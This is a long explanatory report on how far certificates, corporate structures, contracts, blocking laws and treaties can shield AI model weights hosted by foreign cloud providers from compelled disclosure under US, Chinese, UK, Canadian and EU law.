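# Can legal shields protect AI model weights hosted by foreign cloud providers?

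## What is at stake when weights sit on a foreign company's servers

A trained AI model is a set of computer files. The most valuable file holds the model weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. Few developers own all the machines they need to store and run these files, so they rent from a host provider, which may be a large cloud company such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft or Google, or a smaller local firm. The provider answers to the courts and government of its home country, which is often not the developer's. Compelled access occurs when a government or court legally forces a provider to hand over a customer's data or help obtain it. A legal shield is any certificate, company structure, contract, statute or treaty meant to prevent compelled access.

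Governments have argued about compelled access for years, mostly over email, personal data and public records. The dispute intensified in 2026. In June, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, presented a package of proposals and singled out the US CLOUD Act as an obstacle for American providers (Chavez, *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, 2026). The 2018 act lets US authorities demand data from American technology companies wherever the data is stored. On 23 November, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio cabled American diplomats to counter foreign concerns about it (The News International, *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns*, 2026). More is at stake with model weights, because a copy of one file can contain most of what a developer has spent its money on.

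### One file, one copy

According to the American research organisation RAND (2024), a model's weights combine the results of every costly input to the model: computing power, training data and better algorithms. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Running a finished model costs far less. Whoever holds the weights needs only computing power for inference (the work of answering requests) and the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into). RAND notes that the holder might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

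The size of the file follows from multiplication. For a model with 500 billion parameters, each a 16-bit number that takes up 2 bytes:

$$500 \times 10^{9} \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 10^{12}\ \text{bytes} = 1\ \text{terabyte}$$

A network link that carries 10 gigabits per second can transfer a terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. The transfer takes longer with slow disks or network overhead, and less time on a faster link.

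Real models match this arithmetic. SK Telecom's A.X K1, a Korean model, has 519 billion parameters according to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026). The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on its successor, gives 1,038 gigabytes as the minimum memory for running A.X K1 at 16-bit precision, which is exactly 2 bytes per parameter. Developers can make the file smaller by storing each number less precisely. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than five times as many as A.X K1, but Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, put its published file at 1.56 terabytes, which would take about 21 minutes to transfer over the same link. The loss in quality can be small. A.X K2 shrinks from 646 gigabytes at 8-bit precision to 370 at 4-bit and keeps 99% of its average benchmark score.

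Kimi K3 also shows that someone who holds a model's weights needs little else to run it. The chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) published a compressed version and started it on eight of its B300 processors in about 18 minutes. Moonshot had deliberately released the weights to the public, so no secret was lost, but secret weights of the same kind would run the same way.

Model weights are easier to take than the know-how behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a developer can isolate as a discrete digital object, with the techniques used to produce them, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Because the weights are concentrated in this way, a developer can lock them up, but anyone with access can also take them whole. The file may also reveal some of the techniques.

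Copying weights differs from seizing an object because the original keeps working, so the developer may notice nothing. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) stresses that nobody can recall weights once they leave the developer's control. The new holder can remove the model's safeguards, many of which are in the weights themselves, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). A government that obtains weights through a court may face legal limits on what it does with them, and a judge might order it to delete its copy. But the developer has no reliable way to confirm the deletion, so for planning purposes a lawful copy is as permanent as a stolen one.

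Training data are a different sort of asset because a copy does not give its holder a working model, and the holder must still pay for the training. A.X K1 was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At a rule of thumb of 4 bytes of text per token, that is some 40 terabytes, which would take roughly nine hours to copy over the 10-gigabit link. RAND notes that developers often scrape such data from public sources or buy them from commercial aggregators, and so have less exclusive control over them. The sensitive data are those a developer has gathered privately, such as customers' records, and copying these can harm the people in them as well as the developer.

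### Stored, in transit and in use

Whether a provider can hand over a readable file of the weights depends on whether they are stored on a disk, in transit across a network, or in use by a processor. Encryption works well for stored and moving data. If the developer encrypts the file before uploading it and keeps the key, a provider ordered to hand it over can produce only scrambled bytes, as Chavez points out. When the model is in use, however, the processor ordinarily needs the readable numbers in its memory, and keeping the machine's operator from reading them there requires special hardware, an approach called confidential computing.

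Commercial models remain in that readable state while they are in service. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in processor memory, contrasts training, which tends to run on tightly controlled, purpose-built clusters, with inference, which is spread across rented processors and shared data centres in many places. During inference, the same weights stay in place through millions of requests. The copies that earn a developer revenue are therefore also the ones a hosting provider can most easily reach.

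RAND sees some protection in the size of model weights, because unauthorised copying of terabyte files is easier to monitor or prevent. Size offers less protection when the provider copies the file under a legal order, because the provider runs the network and much of the monitoring.

### Why one data centre can answer to several governments

International law lets a state claim authority on more than one ground. Under the territorial principle, a state governs conduct that takes place within its borders or has substantial effects there, so the country where a data centre stands has a claim over it. Under the nationality principle, a state governs its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad, so the country where the operating company has its headquarters also has a claim. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) sets out both principles and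 adds a possible third claimant, the country whose users' data the centre holds. Germany, the United States and Brazil could all make demands of a Frankfurt data centre that an American company runs for Brazilian users.

A claim is some way short of control. Whether a government actually gets the data depends, they write, on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. Nationality is a strong lever in practice because a state can punish a parent company at home, whatever happens at the distant site. The United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to comply with government requests for data regardless of where the data sits. (In the American case much then turns on the control test, which asks whether the company has possession, custody or control of the data.)

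Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how much of the world's computing infrastructure this affects. For each of 193 countries, they asked Perplexity, an AI-assisted search tool, whether the country had any sovereign computing projects, such as data centres, supercomputers or national clouds. They searched by hand when the tool found nothing clear, and manually reviewed every entry before recording it. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, totalling $360 billion of investment. They tried to identify each project's operator, the company that runs the site or provides cloud services from it.

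| Operator | Projects | Investment value | AI projects | AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic company (other countries) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but account for 48% of the value, because they run the expensive sites. Outside China, Chinese companies account for only 6% of projects and 1% of value, though the authors think scarce public data makes these figures too low. They estimate that the US government has some legal authority over about 76% of the world's computing capacity. This combines the 54% located in the United States, according to the market-research firm Synergy Research Group, with 48% of the remaining 46%. The same calculation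 for AI data centres gives 80%.

These totals are rough. The study uses investment as a proxy for computing power, although wages, import costs and bulk discounts differ from place to place. Projects with unknown operators create more uncertainty. The American share of value would be 48% if American companies ran none of them and 84% if they ran all of them. Where the operator is known, the American share is about 75%. The study also puts foreign-run value at about 53%, but this seems to count Chinese firms inside China as foreign, and without them the figure is roughly 49%. The search for "sovereign" projects may well have missed ordinary commercial ones. Richardson and colleagues published the conference version in July 2026, but their data stop in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent building boom.

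The study's percentages count the places where a government has a company it can order to hand over data. How much the order would yield depends on how each customer has set up its files. Some of the study's operators, such as Equinix, mainly rent space to customers who bring their own servers, and these operators may have no readable data to hand over.

### The demand that a shield has to stop

The specific threat is that a government or court serves a lawful demand on the host provider, and the provider produces the files or helps to obtain them. Chavez describes two American versions. Under the CLOUD Act, ordinary legal process can force a provider to produce data that it holds abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government compel a provider to help secretly with surveillance of non-Americans outside the country. That authority lapsed in June 2026,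 but surveillance already certified under it continues into 2027. Gag orders can keep the customer from ever learning of a demand.

Chavez notes that under Executive Order 12333, American agencies can covertly tap networks abroad without involving the provider. A contract with the provider does not protect against this kind of collection.

Legal protection does not stop theft. In October 2026 criminals twice broke into Fireworks AI, an American AI infrastructure company with more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that one intrusion came through a third-party cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. Fireworks at first detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, but in November it confirmed that the intruders had reached datasets and incomplete model weights,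 according to 林 (2026) in the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) had found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, though RAND counts at least one earlier case, and arguably two, in which a leading model leaked irreversibly.

Orders to the developer also fall outside the definition. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, and Anthropic complied by disabling them for everyone until the government reversed its decision. A different host would not have helped, because the order went to the developer. It was also a cutoff order, which stops a service but leaves the files where they are.

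These threats can overlap. RAND's list of 38 routes to stolen weights includes access that an organisation's own leaders approve. Its example is Carnivore, an internet wiretap tool that the FBI used with court authorisation. RAND warns that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, and that defence is much harder for organisations when intelligence services use state power on their own soil. A host provider under a domestic order is in a similar position, and its foreign customer is exposed too.

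### Six kinds of shield and three hosting cases

Legal shields against such demands come in several kinds:

- Certificates, such as France's SecNumCloud qualification, attest that a cloud service meets set requirements, including some on protection from non-EU law.
- Company structures place the service in a separate local firm, at a distance from any foreign parent.
- Contracts commit the provider to steps such as contesting a demand or warning the customer.
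- Blocking laws forbid a company to hand data to a foreign authority except through approved channels.
- Data-transfer rules, such as the EU's adequacy decisions and standard contractual clauses, set conditions for sending personal data abroad, so they fit some training data better than they fit weights.
- Treaties can create a data embassy, a data centre in one country that operates under another country's law.

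Providers increasingly sell these in bundles. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI that give customers more domestic control over infrastructure, data and model deployment. Chavez argues that contracts, corporate structure and product design can reduce the exposure, but that nothing puts an American-owned cloud beyond the American government's reach. That claim can be tested against three hosting arrangements. In each, the developer stores its weights at the site and also serves the model from there, so the provider's machines hold the weights both in storage and in use.

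In Case A, a French developer rents servers in a US cloud provider's Frankfurt region. Germany can claim jurisdiction over the servers because they are on its territory, and the United States can claim jurisdiction over the provider because it is a US company. The main risk is that the US government will order the provider's American headquarters to hand over the weights. The developer's protections against such an order are European law and whatever the provider has promised in its contract.

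In Case B, the same developer uses a French-controlled service built on licensed US software. Google already offers regional clouds run by local partners. No American parent owns the operator, so the claim based on nationality alone no longer applies. But the American licensor may still supply updates and technical support. Under Chavez's test, US legal process can reach the data if a US company can. French ownership therefore shields the weights from that process only if the licensor's staff and software cannot access them.

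Case C reverses the direction, with a US developer placing its weights in a Gulf data centre under a data-embassy agreement that applies American law to the site. The threat comes from the host state, whose police and courts can reach the building and, if the operator is a local company, its managers. The US government has already negotiated AI terms with the United Arab Emirates, including security standards, audits and joint oversight, but Chavez observes that they mostly protect American technology from being diverted to others. The agreement in Case C is meant instead to limit the host state's own legal power. It gives no protection against the US government, which can serve orders on the developer at home.

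## Which laws let a government demand data from a cloud provider

American officials can demand data from a cloud provider under criminal procedure or surveillance law. A prosecutor must be investigating an offence, but can then ask for a particular file, such as a model's weights. An intelligence agency needs a foreign target and collects what that person sends, receives or stores.

### The Stored Communications Act

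The main criminal statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which the CLOUD Act amended in 2018. It restricts when providers may disclose customers' communications and lists the kinds of legal process that compel disclosure. The rules differ between electronic communication services, such as email, which let users send or receive messages, and remote computing services, which offer the public computer storage or processing. One company can provide both, so a court has to classify each service separately, as Vladeck (2021) explains in *Expert Opinion on the Current State of U.S. Surveillance Law and Authorities*, written for Germany's data protection authorities.

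Cloud storage appears to be a remote computing service. In an opinion available on FindLaw, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the plaintiffs had not shown that a company hosting uploaded documents was an electronic communication service, because recipients had to download the files from the company's server. The court's example of a remote computing service was an off-site data bank that keeps medical files for hospitals. A storage account holding model weights is more like that data bank than an email inbox.

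Section 2703 of the Act, printed in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, gives the government three ways to obtain contents from a remote computing service:

- **Warrant.** A judge must find probable cause to believe that the search will uncover evidence of a crime. The government need not tell the customer.
- **Court order under section 2703(d).** The government must offer specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the contents are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. It must notify the customer first, though it can obtain permission to delay the notice.
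- **Subpoena.** A grand jury, a trial court or an agency with statutory authority can demand the contents without a finding of probable cause. The government must give notice, again with the option of delay.

In each case the provider finds the data, copies it and sends it. No officer has to visit the data centre.

In practice, prosecutors mostly seek warrants for content. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires a warrant for stored email, whatever the statute permits. It is less clear whether other cloud files require one. An older Congressional Research Service report, archived by the Federation of American Scientists, found that the few court cases on cloud computing had required less than a warrant. A foreign developer also has a weaker constitutional claim. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the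 Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen when American agents searched his homes in Mexico. If a court applied that reasoning to a French company's files in Frankfurt, only the statute's thresholds would protect them, and the lowest of those is a subpoena with notice.

The law firm CMS gives a more reassuring account in *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*. It stresses that the government cannot use a warrant for bulk collection, because a warrant permits searches only of particular places for particular things. Prosecutors who want data held abroad must also get approval from the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs. However, the ban on bulk collection gives more protection to a customer with ten years of email than to a developer whose main asset is a single file, since a warrant can describe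 that file exactly.

A provider may ask the court to cancel or narrow a section 2703(d) order if the records are unusually voluminous or compliance would be an undue burden. A provider that can copy a terabyte in a quarter of an hour will struggle to show that doing so is an undue burden, even if a terabyte sounds voluminous. The provider can also object that compliance would break foreign law, but the Act provides a specific motion for this only when the country has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States.

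Even before it has a warrant, order or subpoena, the government can use section 2703(f) to require a provider to preserve evidence for 90 days, and for another 90 on request. It doesn't need a judge's approval, and Vladeck notes that even an informal request can trigger the duty. A provider that preserves a storage account may make a copy the customer cannot delete, so a developer that heard of an investigation and moved its weights elsewhere could unknowingly leave a copy behind.

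A court can issue a gag order under section 2705 if it finds reason to believe that notice would endanger someone, lead to the destruction of evidence or seriously jeopardise the investigation.

### Data abroad and the control test

Section 2713 codifies the control test. It requires a provider to preserve, back up or disclose any data that meets the test, whether the data is stored inside or outside the United States. Congress added the section in 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering Microsoft's refusal to hand over email stored in Ireland.

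American courts read "control" broadly, according to an opinion that a University of Cologne scholar wrote for the German Interior Ministry in 2025 (summarized by the Swiss data-law site datenrecht). In the scholar's view, an executive who can have someone send the information controls it. An American parent company can therefore receive an order for data that its German subsidiary holds, as in Case A.

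The Cologne opinion also warns that a European provider with American business may itself come under American jurisdiction. It cites *Plixer v. Scrutinizer*, in which an American court asserted jurisdiction over a German IT company. The company had served around 150 US customers through an English-language website and earned about $200,000 from them over several years. But *Plixer* was a private lawsuit about that same American business, so it is weak authority for ordering a European provider to produce a French customer's weights in an investigation unrelated to the provider's American sales.

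### Whether model weights count as "contents"

The Act's definitions appear to cover model weights, even though Congress wrote it with messages in mind. According to Vladeck, the Act defines an electronic communication as any transfer of "signs, signals, writing, images, sounds, data, or intelligence of any nature" by wire or similar means. Its contents include any information about its substance or meaning. A developer that uploads weights to a storage account transfers data over a wire, so the upload appears to be an electronic communication and the file its contents.

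For a remote computing service, section 2703(b)(2) also requires that the provider hold the communication on the customer's behalf, and that it either received the communication from the customer by electronic transmission or created it by "computer processing" of what the customer transmitted. The processing clause matters because many developers send training data and code to rented machines and create the weights there, rather than uploading finished weights. Training can fairly be described as computer processing of transmitted communications.

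The provider must also hold the material solely to supply storage or processing, without authority to access the contents for any other service. Plain storage meets this condition. A managed AI service may not, for example if the customer lets the provider inspect its models or data to improve other products. Courts have had trouble with the Act's categories in general. *Cloud Cover*, a law review note from before the CLOUD Act, criticized inconsistent rulings, and Lawfare has since published a critique of a California decision that cut back the Act's protections.

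A remote computing service must also serve the public, which some hosts may not do. Vladeck thinks a company serving only its own affiliates would fall outside the definition. A similar argument might apply to a cluster built for one outside customer, or to a data centre where customers bring their own servers and the operator supplies space and power.

The government could still obtain weights that fell outside the Act. Neither the Act's disclosure duties nor its restrictions on disclosure would apply, and prosecutors could use general powers that may have looser requirements. A developer could therefore be worse off if a court decided that its weights were not contents.

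Under the most natural reading of the Act, weights in an ordinary cloud storage account are contents held by a remote computing service, but no court appears to have tested this. The copy in a processor's memory during inference is a harder case. The provider holds it for computer processing, which the Act covers, but the Act does not settle whether a provider controls weights that it could extract only by interfering with a customer's running machine.

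A prosecutor would also have to explain why the weights were evidence. They would most clearly be evidence in a trade-secrets case where an American company accuses a foreign rival of copying its model, because comparing the two sets of weights could prove or disprove the charge. The customer need not be a suspect, since the legal test concerns what the file might show. In most other investigations, emails, access logs and payment records would be more useful, and a judge could reasonably ask what the weights would add.

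### Grand jury subpoenas as a fallback

If the Act does not cover a service, a prosecutor can still use an ordinary grand jury subpoena. A federal grand jury is a panel of citizens that investigates possible crimes and decides whether to bring charges. In practice, the prosecutor issues its subpoenas without a judge's prior approval and without showing probable cause. A recipient can ask a court to cancel a subpoena. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991) that a recipient who challenges relevance must show there is no reasonable possibility that the material will yield information relevant to the investigation.

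These subpoenas also apply to material stored abroad. In its 2017 petition to the Supreme Court in the Microsoft case (copy in the National Security Archive), the US government described a long-standing rule that anyone who receives a subpoena in the United States must produce material within their control, even if they have chosen to store it in another country.

A subpoena for weights is again most open to challenge on whether the provider controls them. *Cloud Cover* compares cloud storage to a rented locker, whose contents the customer may expect to stay private even if the rental itself is no secret. A provider could argue that it only stores the developer's file and that the prosecutor should get a warrant or go to the developer. This argument is stronger for an operator that rents out floor space than for one whose administrators can open the storage account. The developer would at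 least have a better chance of learning about the subpoena, because federal grand jury rules do not bind witnesses to secrecy. A provider can warn its customer unless a separate order forbids it.

Two other American legal tools are less suitable for obtaining weights from a host. National security letters do not require a judge's approval, but Vladeck notes that they cover only records, such as the numbers a person has called, and not content. Civil courts can order broad disclosure before a trial, including the contents of communications, but the Stored Communications Act has no general exception that lets a covered provider give contents to a private litigant. A rival company would therefore normally have to demand the weights from the developer.

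### Section 702 targets people

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) came into force in 2008. It let agencies collect foreign intelligence from providers without a separate court order for each target. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, and Vladeck together describe how it works:

1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification with procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching the results.
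2. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose rulings are mostly classified, reviews the procedures and can approve collection for up to a year. It does not approve individual targets.
3. The government sends directives to providers that require them to assist.
4. Agencies select people who are not "US persons" and whom they reasonably believe to be abroad.
5. A provider must comply with a directive or challenge it in the same court. If it disobeys the court's order, it faces contempt proceedings.

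Agencies identify Section 702 targets by phone number or email address, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The article cites an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a civil-liberties group, puts the fine for ignoring a valid directive at $250,000 a day or more.

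A foreign AI developer could be a target. FISA counts companies as persons, and its definition of foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign power or territory that relates to American national defence or foreign affairs. A laboratory controlled by a foreign government would easily qualify. For a private French company, an agency would have to argue that the company's work was relevant to American security. That argument is easier to make now that the US government treats the most capable models as a security matter, as it did when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. However, Executive Order 14086 bars agencies from collecting foreign trade secrets merely to give American companies a competitive advantage.

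Targeting the company does not by itself give an agency the company's weights. Vladeck explains that agencies have used section 702 to collect both data in transit and data at rest, and that what matters is whether the provider possesses the data, whoever owns it. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* notes that Apple lists photos, email and device backups among the things a FISA order can require, and infers that section 702 could cover them too. An agency might therefore obtain files from a storage account tied to a target's email address. It is not publicly known whether an agency has ever treated a company's model files as a target's communications. Engineers' email is a more obvious thing to collect, and it could contain passwords or design notes that help someone obtain the weights another way.

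### Which providers must assist

Until 2024, section 702 covered telecommunications carriers, the two kinds of service in the Stored Communications Act and any other communication service provider with access to communications. Vladeck thought these definitions already covered far more businesses than Congress had intended. But according to datenrecht, a data centre refused a directive in 2022 because it did not consider itself an electronic communication service provider. The surveillance court agreed, and its court of review upheld the ruling in 2023.

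Congress responded in April 2024 by adding a category for any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. Hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants are exempt. According to the Cologne opinion, the wording is broad enough to cover hairdressers, dental practices and office landlords, since they all have access to computers or wireless routers. Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, conceded that the provision was poorly drafted and promised to correct it. Congress made a partial correction, but its exact scope is classified.

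For AI hosting, the new category matters most to operators that own the building and leave the servers to their customers. Such an operator might fall outside the Stored Communications Act because it supplies no storage or processing service, yet still have access to the equipment. A directive cannot make encrypted data readable to the operator, but it might require the operator to let an agency connect to the machines.

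Nationality and location still matter under section 702, though less clearly than under the CLOUD Act. In Vladeck's view, section 702 may well cover data that an American company or its EU subsidiary stores in Europe. If a non-American company holds foreigners' data outside the United States, the section may not apply, and agencies would then rely on Executive Order 12333. A company cannot use European law as a defence against a section 702 directive, because the section applies notwithstanding any other provision of law.

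The 2024 wording could apply to the American software licensor of the French-controlled operator in Case B, even though the operator itself looks safer than an American provider. If the licensor's engineers can log in to the French servers to install updates, the licensor is arguably a service provider with access to equipment that stores communications. The government could then send its demand to the licensor in the United States without approaching the French operator.

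### Repeal, directives that survive and the stricter Title I test

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 after a months-long standoff over privacy and the leadership of the top US spy office (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A powerful spying ability will sunset on Friday*). The lapse repealed all of FISA's Title VII, which contained the section. Collection continues under a transition clause that keeps existing orders, authorisations and directives in force until they expire. The Brennan Center dates the FISA court's latest approval to 17 March 2026, which would allow collection until March 2027. The order remains unpublished, and the Congressional Research Service cites lawmakers and congressional aides as its source for the March approval.

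Providers have little reason to stop cooperating, because the transition clause preserves both their protection from lawsuits and the court's power to punish refusal. When Yahoo refused a directive in 2008, after the law that preceded section 702 had lapsed, the surveillance court ordered it to comply. A host provider that had never received a directive would have a better argument for refusing. The clause plainly preserves directives issued before the repeal, but it is less clear whether officials can use a surviving authorisation to send a directive to a new company.

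Once the authorisations expire, the government will generally need an individual order under Title I of FISA. The attorney general must approve each application, which goes to a judge of the surveillance court without the target's knowledge. The application must describe the target, the information sought and the length of the surveillance. The judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and is using or about to use the place or facility under surveillance.

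That test would exclude most private AI developers. FISA's definition of a foreign power covers governments, entities that a government directs and controls, and several other groups, such as international terrorist organisations. An independent French company does not become a foreign power just because its model is strategically important. A state-controlled laboratory might qualify. Even then, Title I mainly governs surveillance inside the United States, so it would be poorly suited to obtaining a file from a disk in Frankfurt. The attorney general can authorise some surveillance without a court order, but only of channels that foreign powers use exclusively or of property they openly and exclusively control, which rules out a commercial cloud.

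The stricter test may never take full effect. On 18 November, Baratta reported that Senator Mike Rounds wanted to restore section 702 through the annual defence bill before the new Congress takes over in January (*Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants a vote before then because he expects the new Congress to pass a very different version. Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal in the current session without major reforms (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). Advocacy groups have urged Congress to keep the measure out of the defence bill (Common Dreams, *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*, 2026). Negotiators had not settled the question as of 18 November, the date of the latest news in *The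 restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, published on 4 December.

The reform that dominates this debate, supported by Wyden and others, would require agencies to get a warrant before they search the collected data for Americans' communications. It would do little for a foreign developer because it would leave searches for foreigners' data as they are. A proposal to narrow the definition of covered providers matters more to foreign customers. The Congressional Research Service mentions one Senate bill, S. 3893, that contains both changes, and a House bill, H.R. 8035, that would extend the old law without changes.

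If Congress does nothing, agencies may collect more intelligence without providers' help. In June, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, both Republican committee chairs, urged the administration to find other ways to collect intelligence on the affected targets and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap.

### China, the United Kingdom, Canada and the European Union

China's statutes are the broadest and set the fewest public conditions. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence bodies request that help. Under Article 35 of the Data Security Law, organisations must also cooperate when police or state security bodies collect data to protect national security or investigate crime. The authorities must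 first complete "strict approval" procedures, but the article does not require a court order. This law covers model weights whether or not they count as communications, because Article 3 defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form.

The targeted equipment interference warrant is the warrant in the United Kingdom's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that best fits stored weights. It authorises officials to interfere with equipment to obtain communications, equipment data or "any other information". An intelligence service must show that the warrant is proportionate and that it is necessary for national security, for tackling serious crime or, where national security is also involved, for the country's economic well-being. A minister issues the warrant, and an independent judicial commissioner normally has to approve it before it takes effect. A telecommunications operator,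 a term that covers many cloud companies, must take reasonably practicable steps to help and commits an offence if it reveals the warrant without permission. The government can enforce the duty to help in court against an operator in the United Kingdom, but has less leverage over one with no presence there.

In criminal investigations, a Crown Court judge can also order a person outside the United Kingdom to produce electronic data under the Crime (Overseas Production Orders) Act 2019, according to CMS. The power depends on an international agreement, such as the one between the United Kingdom and the United States that took effect in October 2022. A British court could use it to order an American hosting provider directly to produce data.

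In Canada, police can ask a judge or justice for a production order under section 487.014 of the Criminal Code. They must show reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed or will commit an offence, and that the recipient of the order possesses or controls data that will provide evidence of it. The Code's definition of data includes symbols that a computer system can process, which fits model weights well. In September 2025, an Ontario court ordered the Canadian subsidiary of the French provider OVHcloud to produce account data from servers in France, the United Kingdom and Australia, according to CMS. The order did not cover customers' stored files, and OVHcloud has asked a higher court to review it.

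The European Union has a comparable power. Since August 2026, the e-Evidence Regulation has let an authority in one member state (except Denmark, which does not take part) send a European Production Order to a provider's establishment or legal representative in another, without going through the second state's courts. The order applies "regardless of the location of the data", so a provider that offers services in the EU cannot refuse merely because its servers are in Virginia.

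Model weights fit the regulation's definition of content data, which includes any digital data other than subscriber and traffic data. The regulation applies to online services that store data for users if storage is a defining part of the service. A judge or court must issue or approve an order for content, and the offence under investigation must usually carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. The authority should ordinarily address the company that controls the data, which is an advantage for the developer. It may go directly to the host only if it cannot identify that company or if approaching it might harm the investigation.

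Europe also has a law that lets authorities demand data regardless of where it is stored, even though some European officials object to the CLOUD Act's reach. The European law is narrower because it covers only criminal proceedings and has no equivalent of section 702, though European countries have their own intelligence laws.

### The powers compared

| Power | Trigger | Approval | Secrecy | Fit to weights |
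|---|---|---|---|---|
| US warrant under the Stored Communications Act | Evidence of a crime | Judge, on probable cause | No notice to the customer; possible gag order on the provider | Good for ordinary cloud storage, but apparently untested |
| US subpoena or section 2703(d) order under the same Act | Criminal investigation | Judge for the order; no prior approval for a subpoena | Notice to the customer, with possible delay | Same as for a warrant, though a court may insist on a warrant |
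| US grand jury subpoena outside the Act | Possible relevance to a criminal investigation | No prior approval | Provider can usually tell the customer | Possible fallback; provider may dispute control |
| US section 702, under surviving directives | Foreign intelligence about a non-US person abroad | Court approves yearly procedures, not each target | Classified | Indirect; depends on targeting the developer or its staff |
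| US FISA Title I | Target is a foreign power or its agent | Surveillance court judge, on probable cause | Classified | Poor for private developers; possible for state-controlled ones |
| Chinese intelligence and data security laws | Intelligence work, national security or crime | Internal official approval; no court order required | Duty to keep intelligence work secret | Very good; "data" covers any electronic record |
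| UK equipment interference warrant | National security, serious crime or related economic interests | Minister and judicial commissioner | Unauthorised disclosure is an offence | Good; covers "any other information" |
| Canadian production order | Evidence of an offence | Judge or justice | Court can forbid disclosure | Good if the provider possesses or controls the file |
| European Production Order for content | Usually an offence with a maximum sentence of three years or more | Judge or court | Authority can delay notice | Good for storage services; request normally goes to the developer first |

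## Laws that forbid the provider to comply

Some governments have blocking laws, which let companies comply with foreign demands for data only through approved channels. The usual channel is a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one country's authorities ask another's to collect evidence. A blocking law does not cancel the foreign order, so a provider can face two contradictory duties. Europe has several such laws, and which one applies depends partly on what the data contains.

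### Personal data, trade secrets or both

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, which is any information relating to an identifiable person. Training data often contains a lot of it, such as names in scraped forum posts or customers' records. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, restricts foreign governments' access to non-personal data. The European Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026) confirms that the GDPR still governs personal data.

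Weights are harder to classify. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, considered models trained on personal data in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Some cannot be anonymous, such as a model tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. In others, personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters even though nobody designed the model to reproduce it. The EDPB treats such a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of each of these events is insignificant:

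- Someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model.
- Someone obtains such data by querying the model, intentionally or not.

The test must hold for every person in the training data. It takes into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

Direct access to a model counts in deciding whether it contains personal data, and anyone who holds the weights file can probe it without the filters and usage limits of a public service. The EDPB accepts that an internal model, open only to employees, may need less testing than a public one, but it also asks authorities to consider unintended disclosure. A developer that trained a language model on scraped web pages would struggle to prove that nobody can extract personal data from its weights. Since nobody can neatly separate the weights that encode personal data from the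 rest, the GDPR would in practice govern the whole file.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner had taken a different view in July 2024, arguing that a language model stores no personal data because its parameters hold statistical relationships instead of records. In November 2025, a Munich court took a view closer to the EDPB's when it found that OpenAI's models contained memorised song lyrics. That was a copyright case, but the court had to decide a similar question about what weights contain.

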